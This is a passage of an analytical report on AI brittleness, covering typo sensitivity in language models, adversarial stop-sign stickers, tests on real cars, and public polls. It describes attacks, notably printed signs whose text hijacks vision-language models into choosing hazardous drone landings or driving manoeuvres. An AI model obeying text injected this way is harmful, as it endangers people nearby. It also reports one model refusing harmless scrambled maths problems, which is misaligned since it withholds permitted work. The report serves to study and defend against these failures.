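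Correcting the text beforehand also worked poorly. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on BoolQ. On GSM8K with swapped letters, it made the results worse, because it could replace a damaged word with the wrong real word. Asking the model to repair the text lowered its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

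### Typos that change the question

The typos could also fall on digits. If 48 becomes 84, the original answer is no longer right. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which one of the four open models had solved the GSM8K problem without typos. Swaps made the answer wrong 77% of the time when they hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. A person who saw only the altered number would also give the "wrong" answer, so many of the errors after number swaps are not failures of the model. The 33% rate for other swaps is still high. The analysis does not cover GPT-5.4, so it's unclear how much of that model's loss on GSM8K comes from altered numbers.

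Golsefid avoided this problem by discarding altered questions whose numbers had changed. A language model rewrote the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 rewritten questions. Six of the seven ways were meant to leave the answer the same, while the last made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to point this out.

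For the first six kinds, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model answers test $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $m_i$ be the share of the text that the change affected. Golsefid's measure of stability gives more weight to larger changes:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\sum_i s_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
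| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typos and similar noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Extra background material | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed almost as well as before under the first five kinds of change. Irrelevant sentences, which had distracted the models of 2023, made only GPT-4o mini do much worse. All four models did worse when the added text included instructions to use the wrong operation or ignore the task. But obeying such an instruction is not clearly a failure, since the user may seem to be asking for something else.

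When an unanswerable question had an impossible premise, the three commercial models pointed this out only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from sensitivity to wording because the change to the question also changes the correct response.

o4-mini's result on typos in Golsefid's study contrasts sharply with that of GPT-5.4, which, with reasoning turned on, fell to 73% on GSM8K with swaps. Protecting the numbers may explain much of the difference. Severity may explain some too, but the two scales are hard to compare because Zhu and colleagues count altered words, while Golsefid measures how much of the character sequence changed. Golsefid's study is also limited because it covers only one kind of mathematics and used language models both to write the altered questions and to help check them.

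### Scrambled text and refusals

Golikov and colleagues made much harsher changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. Their 13 transformations include reversing the order of the words, alternating the letters of two problems and writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt gives the rule where needed, so a person could recover the original with pen and paper.

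GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models did much worse, with average losses of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Qwen3-30B scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated, which splits up nearly every familiar token. Text direction affected even Gemini, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

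The scoring makes some of these losses hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals and suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its safeguards. A refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so some models may have failed because they ran out of tokens while decoding the text.

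Few users write their questions vertically in a grid, so these results provide little evidence about everyday wording. The milder changes in the same test, such as inserting "not not" before a word, had relatively little effect on any model's performance.

### Whether reasoning makes a model sturdier

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasoning protects a model, at least against distractions. The researchers generated 2,880 logic problems, each with a set of rules and a conclusion that the tested model had to label true, false or unknown. The distractors were extra rules that shared terms with the real ones but could not change the answer. A language model translated the logical formulas into English and back, and a theorem prover checked that the answer had not changed.

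| Model | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning on | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 76.7% | 50.4% |

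Each figure covers 576 problems, many more than in the tests of GPT-5.4 with typos. Added length does not explain the losses. Qwen3-32B still scored 75.7% when Zheng and colleagues padded the original problems with about as much meaningless text as 20 distractors add.

Reasoning reduced the loss in both models that Zheng and colleagues tested with and without it, but Qwen3-32B still lost 26 points with reasoning on. The comparison for GPT-5.4 is also limited because, without reasoning, the model was already poor at these problems and labelled 88% of the false conclusions "unknown". Part of the benefit of reasoning is therefore that it enables the model to do the task.

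The two results for GPT-5.4 can both be right. Working through a logic problem step by step lets a model identify which rules matter. But a typo damages the question before the reasoning starts, and more reasoning cannot recover a number that the text no longer contains. Extra steps can even make the answer worse if they build on a misread word. Sun and colleagues found something similar with pictures, where distracting details reduced accuracy more in reasoning variants than in their base models.

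Golikov and colleagues describe another way long reasoning could do harm. When they asked models to solve several unrelated, unaltered problems in one go, the open models became less accurate on the last one. While working on it, the open models they examined still gave 10–16.5% of their attention in the middle and late layers to the earlier problems and solutions. This may also happen with the intermediate steps of a single problem, but the experiment does not test that directly.

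Still, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on the scrambled problems at its highest reasoning setting. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning makes damaged text harder to read. But the model had been told how to decode most of that text, and people who make typos don't provide such instructions. Testing both modes on the same few thousand questions, with the numbers left intact, would do much to settle the dispute. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not hold for later ones.

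### Memorised answers and unfamiliar wording

A model can fail on an altered problem because it had memorised the original, or because it is sensitive to wording even in problems it was not trained on. Public benchmarks such as GSM8K make the two causes hard to separate. Memorisation can also hide sensitivity, since a model that has memorised a famous problem may still answer it correctly despite typos. The small drops in accuracy that strong models show on altered GSM8K and AIME problems are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

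New problems avoid most of this difficulty. Zheng and colleagues generated theirs from scratch, so memorised answers cannot explain the losses from distractors. They also found that the subject affected scores even when the logic was identical. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 96.7% when the rules were about university life and 77.9% when they were about mathematics. In one case the rules stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model used facts about Mersenne numbers from outside the problem to label a conclusion true, although the rules left that conclusion undecided.

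In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of GSM-Symbolic to mathematical olympiad problems. One of their templates leaves the three side lengths of a triangle blank and comes with a short program that computes the answer. They plan to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and to report results for the two halves separately. If rewording hurts performance as much on the unpublished problems as on the published ones, memorisation cannot be the main cause of the drop.

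Early examples from Štefánik and colleagues show that strong models still fail this way on particular problems. GPT-5.2's score on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on another fell from 60% to 30% after typos were added. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so these cases don't show how common such failures are. The competition's final results are due on 1 December 2026.

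## Whether such failures matter outside the laboratory

A wrong answer that is harmless on a benchmark could hurt people if a car or drone acts on it. Researchers disagree about how serious this danger is. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, see adversarial examples as a huge risk to AI in vehicles. Sceptics argue that laboratory attacks rarely matter, because vehicles have several sensors and criminals have easier ways to get what they want. Much of this dispute goes back to experiments with stop signs in 2017.

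### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, asked whether a perturbation could work on a real object. A camera in a moving car records a sign from changing distances and angles and may not register very faint changes. An attacker can alter the sign but not the background. The researchers therefore looked for a single pattern that would fool a classifier across many photographs of the sign. In some versions they confined the pattern to patches resembling graffiti, which people could easily see but would probably take for vandalism.

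The researchers built two sign classifiers and assumed the attacker knew everything about them. They trained one on 17 kinds of American sign, and it classified 91% of unaltered images correctly. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it classified 95.7% correctly.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one.

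| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in stationary tests | Success in drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the American classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

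The experiment also left out much of what a car has to do. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand so that the classifier received little besides the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the black and white stickers made the American classifier give the chosen wrong answer about 70% of the time and some wrong answer 90% of the time. The German classifier gave the chosen wrong answer about 60% of the time and some wrong answer 100% of the time. They did not test a *detector*, which has to find the sign in a street scene before labelling it. They also did not test an attacker without inside knowledge, or a vehicle that brakes or steers by itself. Their results therefore don't show that stickers would make a self-driving car run a stop sign.

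### The objection from distance and angle

In July 2017, the month the stop-sign study first appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement protects a car. As the car approaches a sign, its camera takes many pictures from different positions. Even if a perturbation works in some of them, the car will read most of the others correctly.

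In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used detector, then printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre away, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered by a repeated gradient attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Because the paper signs were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

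But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Distance also did not always weaken the perturbations. The researchers tested one-step perturbations designed against a separate sign classifier, and YOLO found 47% of the signs altered this way from half a metre but only 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the corresponding unaltered signs. Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, the researchers did not design any of these attacks to work from many viewpoints.

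In October, the same group replied to the stop-sign study with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the study's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

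Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut out each sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and because the box is rarely exact, the pattern keeps shifting within it. This is a good reason not to treat the two classifiers as stand-ins for a car. However, Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers to fool those classifiers, so the test mainly showed that the stickers did not transfer to the detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

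By December 2017, three of the four sceptics had fooled both detectors themselves. The patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) also worked on physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their method worked against YOLO. Changes in distance and angle therefore make an attack harder and more conspicuous, but not impossible.

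### Tests on production cars

Neither side had tested the software in cars that people drive. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions, and calls this the first successful physical attack on such a system. The result did not show whether other cars had the same weakness.

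Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, including the one from the stop-sign study. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed the altered signs against two publicly available detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. They then drove each car towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the driver a sign it should have displayed.

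Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The researchers tried each one three times. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, far below the 51.6% average that the original studies had reported for transfer to unfamiliar systems.

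Both successful combinations affected the same car's stop-sign function, and one of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

Three trials are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not generally carry over to commercial cars.

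### Why memory protects against some attacks

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored the sign and its location until they passed that location.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work only once. If there are $n$ independent moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, then

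$$P(\text{hide a sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{create a false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment would hide it throughout only 35% of approaches, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment would create at least one on 65% of approaches. Real moments are not independent, because successive pictures resemble one another, but the difference between the two kinds of attack remains. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network.

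Memory can't fully explain the car tests, though. The car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs, while two attacks fooled a car that had memory. Differences between the cars' own networks and the public ones probably mattered too.

The commercial tests also covered only attempts to hide signs, although the systems' memory makes false signs the easier attack. A sign missing from the display is a fault, but we can't infer from it what the car would do at a junction. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high, because it counts every sale by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

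Tracking objects from frame to frame gives more modest protection. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) finds that it makes attacks on self-driving systems harder, but that carefully designed attacks can still succeed reliably.

### Printed signs that models read as instructions

Some experimental drones and cars use a vision-language model to process a scene and choose an action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sign with a few plain words could make such a model choose a dangerous action. Unlike faint perturbations, these signs can be read by anyone who knows the language, and no ε limits how much they change the image. A driver who read one would still see that pedestrians are crossing, but the model may treat any text in the scene as an instruction, a weakness that security researchers call *prompt injection*.

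UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* brought the work to wider attention in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 68.1% of simulated drone landings and 81.8% of tests with DriveLM, a research system that queries a vision-language model about the road before choosing a manoeuvre. The current version of the study has the same figure for DriveLM but 72.8% for the landings, so the 68.1% may come from an earlier version.

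Both figures are for GPT-4o, on the pictures the researchers used to design the signs. They also tested the signs on new pictures, and repeated the experiments with InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The percentages below show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Pictures | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
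|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for a drone | Simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a police car from a drone | Simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choose a manoeuvre with DriveLM | Street photographs with a sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Stop a small robot car before an obstacle | Photographs of a printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

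The signs worked on GPT-4o nearly as well with new pictures as with the old ones. InternVL often gave the dangerous answer without any sign, so the attack's success rates against it overstate the attack's effect. On the new street photographs, the sign raised the rate of dangerous answers by only 18 percentage points.

None of these tests used a full-sized car. The DriveLM figures count single decisions about still photographs. Burbano and colleagues also ran a continuous flight simulation, in which the model's choices affected where the drone went. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

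The robot test took place indoors, with a second small vehicle blocking the way. In one case GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if it moved forward, then took the words on the sign to mean that it was safe. The model had detected the obstacle, so better vision alone would not have prevented the mistake.

Instructing vehicles to ignore all text would cause other problems. Burbano and colleagues point out that signs held up by road workers can be important for safety, and that self-driving cars already struggle to understand workers who use them. They argue that a machine should judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. Their tests used general-purpose models, and they leave open how models trained specifically for driving would respond.

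### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A camera system can also recognise an object correctly but misjudge its distance. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), published on 22 September, describes this weakness in *stereo cameras*, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two pictures. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the lenses and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance is

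$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. Repeated patterns make this difficult because one stripe looks much like the next. If the software matches the wrong stripes and measures a shift twice as large as the true one, a car 20 metres away appears to be 10 metres away.

The researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The tests included simulations and runs with a real vehicle at a controlled site, not on public roads.

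The university's announcement gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often the effect would occur in traffic. But Rampazzi warns that ordinary repeated patterns, such as a striped fence, can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team's defences detect ambiguous patterns or change how the AI models respond to them, instead of adding more examples to the training data. The team plans to present the study at a security conference in November.

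### How much protection several sensors give

Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology, said in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) that an attack using printed signs would matter only if a vehicle relied on a single vision-language model for everything from sensing to control. Its own system combines several models with separate safety rules. An unnamed source at another self-driving company said that no production car yet relies solely on a vision-language model. These companies have an interest in reassuring the public, but the claim about current cars is consistent with the tests, which used research systems.

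Mobileye gives the example of a car deciding whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This amounts to a majority vote. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote is then wrong with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

If an attacker fools the camera every time, the vote is wrong whenever either of the other sensors is:

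$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2\%.$$

The vote would stop about 98% of these attacks, but the car would still make the wrong decision roughly 67 times as often as without an attacker. In practice, bad weather or a shared software fault can affect several sensors at once, which would weaken the protection further.

The benefit also depends on what the other sensors can measure. A car that misses a stop sign may still brake for crossing traffic, as Ismail notes, because radar and lidar can detect the other vehicles. Those sensors cannot read a speed limit, so a map is a better check for that. Mobileye also uses data from other vehicles to give less weight to a new sign that those vehicles did not follow, but this could delay its response to a genuine temporary sign.

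A second camera offers little protection against the Florida patterns, because the error arises from comparing images from two cameras. Radar or lidar could correct the distance estimate, but only if the vehicle relies on them enough. The university's announcement mentions neither, so the braking result may not apply to vehicles that have them. Many drones and small robots may lack these sensors because they add weight and cost.

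### What attackers do in practice

The sceptics' second argument concerns who might carry out an attack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together researchers and practitioners to ask why companies remain sceptical of thousands of studies on weaknesses in machine learning, and included three real-world case studies. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack.

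*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives practical reasons for this in software that looks for intruders on a computer network. An outsider normally has no access to the software's parameters and cannot freely submit test inputs. The software's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one separately, as they could with the pixels of an image. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model take fewer resources and are more practical. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise questions how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

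This argument is strong against the assumption that every attacker has full knowledge and unlimited patience. It is a weaker reason to ignore brittleness, because an attacker may not need gradients to exploit it. The printed signs worked without access to the models' parameters. Designing the altered stop signs that fooled a production car did require gradients, but the researchers computed them on public detectors, and anyone could then print the signs.

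Confirmed attacks are easiest to find in email and on the web. By 2004, spammers were padding their emails with innocent words. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues cite analyses of real phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords, as evidence that criminals evade machine-learning detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages. These cases show that people deliberately exploit weaknesses in deployed models, though usually with simpler methods than those in most academic studies.

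Few such attacks are confirmed elsewhere. Researchers carried out the attacks in the driving studies described above. Researchers have also fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, but Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting varied little in that work. In medicine, the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues lost accuracy on scans from another hospital, though no one had attacked it.

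Attacks may have occurred even though none have been confirmed. If a car misses an altered sign, investigators may put it down to an ordinary recognition error, especially if someone has removed the stickers by then. A company may also have little reason to publicise an attack on its own system.

Differences in incentives may explain part of the pattern. A phisher can try thousands of pages at little cost and profits from each one that gets through. Someone who alters a road sign has to be there in person, risks being seen and usually gains no money from a crash. These differences make attacks on cars less likely to become routine, but they do little to deter someone who wants to cause harm.

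## What the public believes about fooling AI

Pollsters have asked people a lot about AI, but very little about whether someone could fool it. Many people distrust AI, expect it to destroy jobs or worry that others will use it to deceive them. We can't infer from these attitudes whether they think a sticker on a road sign can make a working system fail, because someone can find chatbots unreliable without ever having thought about an attacker.

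*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. In the hacking questions it describes, attackers use AI as a tool. In 2023, for example, 81% of about 1,000 registered US voters were very or extremely concerned about people using AI to hack their personal data.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) sorts 251 studies of public attitudes by topic. Ten studies concern self-driving vehicles and 26 concern healthcare, but no topic covers deliberate attempts to make AI fail. The "security" topic seems to cover the use of AI in fields such as policing and defence. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "public attitudes" and "public perception", so they may have missed relevant studies that use other terms.

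*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with industry practitioners. Most had heard of evasion, the technical name for attacks that alter a model's input. They answered an average of 6.64 out of 8 machine learning questions correctly, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public knows.

### The stop-sign survey

The most direct evidence on non-experts comes from *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022). The paper concerns cars that drive themselves but sometimes prompt a person to take over. A driver who knows what can cause the car to make mistakes has a better chance of reacting in time.

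The online questionnaire had 62 questions. Ten tested general knowledge, such as whether electric toothbrushes require AI. Others covered respondents' exposure to AI, their trust in it, its role in self-driving cars and its future in driving. Only four were about stop signs.

All participants saw a picture of an ordinary stop sign and one of the same sign under a multicoloured transparent film. The film's pattern came from the method that Eykholt and colleagues had used to fool sign classifiers, but nobody told the participants this. Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each picture, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

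| Statement | Average for the ordinary sign | Average for the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| "Current AI technology" would recognise the picture as a stop sign (paraphrased) | 4.50 | 4.15 |

Garcia and colleagues concluded that people correctly expected the altered sign to be harder for AI, since their rating of the AI fell by 0.35 points and their rating of themselves by only 0.04. They also concluded that people still greatly overestimated the AI, because in laboratory tests a classifier had recognised none of the signs altered this way.

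The 0.35-point drop is too large to be chance, but many participants may not have expected any difference. Ratings were whole numbers, so if nobody rated the AI higher on the altered sign, at most 35% of people could have rated it lower. Everyone also saw both signs, which may have suggested that the altered one was supposed to cause trouble.

Whether people overestimated the AI depends on which AI they had in mind. The 0% result came from a classifier that the attackers knew completely, using a pattern designed to fool it, whereas the statement was about "current AI technology" in general. The altered signs did not fool the standard detectors that Lu and colleagues tried, and such attacks rarely worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. A participant who expected AI to recognise the sign could have been right about many systems, though probably without knowing why.

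An average of 4.15 also measures how strongly people agreed, not how often they expected the AI to succeed. Someone who "somewhat agrees" might think the AI has a 60% or a 95% chance of succeeding.

People who trusted AI more in driving were also more confident that it would recognise the altered sign, although the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.27). Respondents' confidence was not significantly related to how well they said they understood AI. Some may have been expressing a general feeling about AI without knowing about this particular weakness.

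### What an online sample can show

Garcia and colleagues' sample is a narrow basis for conclusions about the public. They recruited 281 people through Old Dominion University in Virginia and gave them course credit for taking part. They excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, which told people to choose "strongly disagree". The remaining 205 had an average age of about 22, and 74% were women.

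The students were all at one university and had a reason to sign up, which is a bigger problem than the online format. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) also used online interviews, along with telephone ones, but its 1,036 adults came from a panel recruited by random selection across the United States. Recruiting another 2,000 students would make the averages more precise without making the group more typical.

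The comparison between the two signs is more reliable than the ratings themselves because the same students judged both, so any peculiarity of students would distort it only by affecting one rating more than the other. The rating of 4.15 could easily differ in another group. Pew Research Center's *Older Americans more wary than younger adults about prospect of driverless cars* (2022) suggests that it might be lower among older people, most of whom said such cars would be easy to hack.

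Garcia and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of pictures and one kind of attack. Their survey can't show what people think about faint perturbations, which leave a sign looking normal.

### Hacking and driverless cars

The closest national survey question to "Is AI easily fooled?" is now almost five years old. Pew Research Center asked Americans what would happen if driverless cars became widespread, and 76% said their computer systems would definitely or probably be "easily hacked in ways that put safety at risk". According to eMarketer's *Attitudes Toward the Widespread Use of Driverless Cars According to US Adults* (2022), 10,260 adults answered the survey online between 1 and 7 November 2021. Researchers still rely on the survey. A University of California San Diego study of attitudes to driverless cars, described in HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't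 Trust Driverless Cars* (2026), uses answers that 4,631 adults in Pew's panel gave in late 2021.

In January 2018, 67% of Americans were already somewhat or very concerned about cyber threats to driverless cars, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Concerned About Cybersecurity of Self-Driving Cars* (2018).

However, hacking usually means breaking into a computer. Someone who alters a stop sign doesn't touch the car's software, and the camera works as intended. People who fear hackers may not have considered that a sign could cause the same kind of accident. Or they may have used the word for any kind of sabotage. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between the two.

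The format of a question can also change the result. Feedbagel's *UK survey finds 66% oppose driverless cars* summarises a poll of 1,000 British adults in which only 12% named hacking as a worry, compared with 24% for safety and 18% for technical failures. The summary doesn't identify the pollster, so the figures need caution. The gap between 12% and 76% may reflect the format of the questions rather than a less worried British public. Many people will agree that hacking is likely when a pollster suggests it, even if they wouldn't mention it first themselves.

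Newer American surveys focus on comfort and trust. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had already ridden in a self-driving car wanted this just as much as others did. Manual control would be a sensible precaution against an altered sign, but just as sensible against a flat tyre or a software crash, so we can't tell from this answer which failures people expect.

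### Wrong answers from chatbots

Three American polls in 2026, from Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and the health research organisation KFF, asked about errors or reliability in AI-generated information.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 March, 1,397 US adults | How much of the time people can "trust the information generated by AI" | Almost all of the time 3%, most of the time 18%, only some of the time 49%, hardly ever 27% |
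| AP-NORC | 29 July to 10 August, 1,036 US adults | Whether it is easy to check that AI-generated information is accurate | 20% said it was easy |
| AP-NORC | Same poll | How likely people are to consider something factual if "it is verified by an AI bot or agent" | 9% very likely or more, 66% unlikely |
| KFF | 7 to 31 May, 2,480 US adults | How confident people are that they can tell true health information from false when using AI | 56% of users were confident |

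Distrust of AI-generated information is therefore widespread, and it isn't new. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the same question in April 2025, 51% said they could trust such information only some of the time and 24% said hardly ever. People still use the tools, and the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between the two polls, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

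The KFF result concerns people's confidence in themselves. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* gives the 56% as a share of those who use AI for health information at least monthly. In an earlier KFF poll, from 2024, 56% of all adults were *not* confident that they could tell whether what chatbots told them was true. The two figures don't show that confidence has grown, because the first covers only these users and health information, while the second covers all adults and any kind of information. Neither poll tested whether people could spot a false answer.

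Poll answers about AI in medicine depend on who is asked and what the alternative to AI is. In another KFF poll, 65% of AI users said they turned to AI partly because its information felt as reliable as a health professional's, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. The poll questioned 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*). Only 32% of them had used AI for health information or advice, so the 65% figure excludes most of the public. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 81% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human doctor involved even if an AI system proved more reliable.

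None of these questions mentions an attacker. A chatbot can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, because the user made a typo or because someone planted misleading text in a page it read. People who say they hardly ever trust AI could have any of these causes in mind. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that warns chatbot users about risks, also omits attackers. It lists incorrect facts, harmful advice, manipulative AI behaviour, bias, privacy and overreliance, but not manipulation of the chatbot by someone else.

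*Are You Sure?* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Beforehand, 97.0% of participants trusted agents to perform tasks correctly, and 75.3% felt sure they could notice problems. The researchers then exposed them to attacks through the agents. Even in the medical task, which participants rated as the riskiest, they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks. People who worked in the relevant field did worse than the others. The participants clearly overrated their own vigilance, but the survey questions don't show whether they already believed that someone could turn an agent against them.

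### How the idea reached the public

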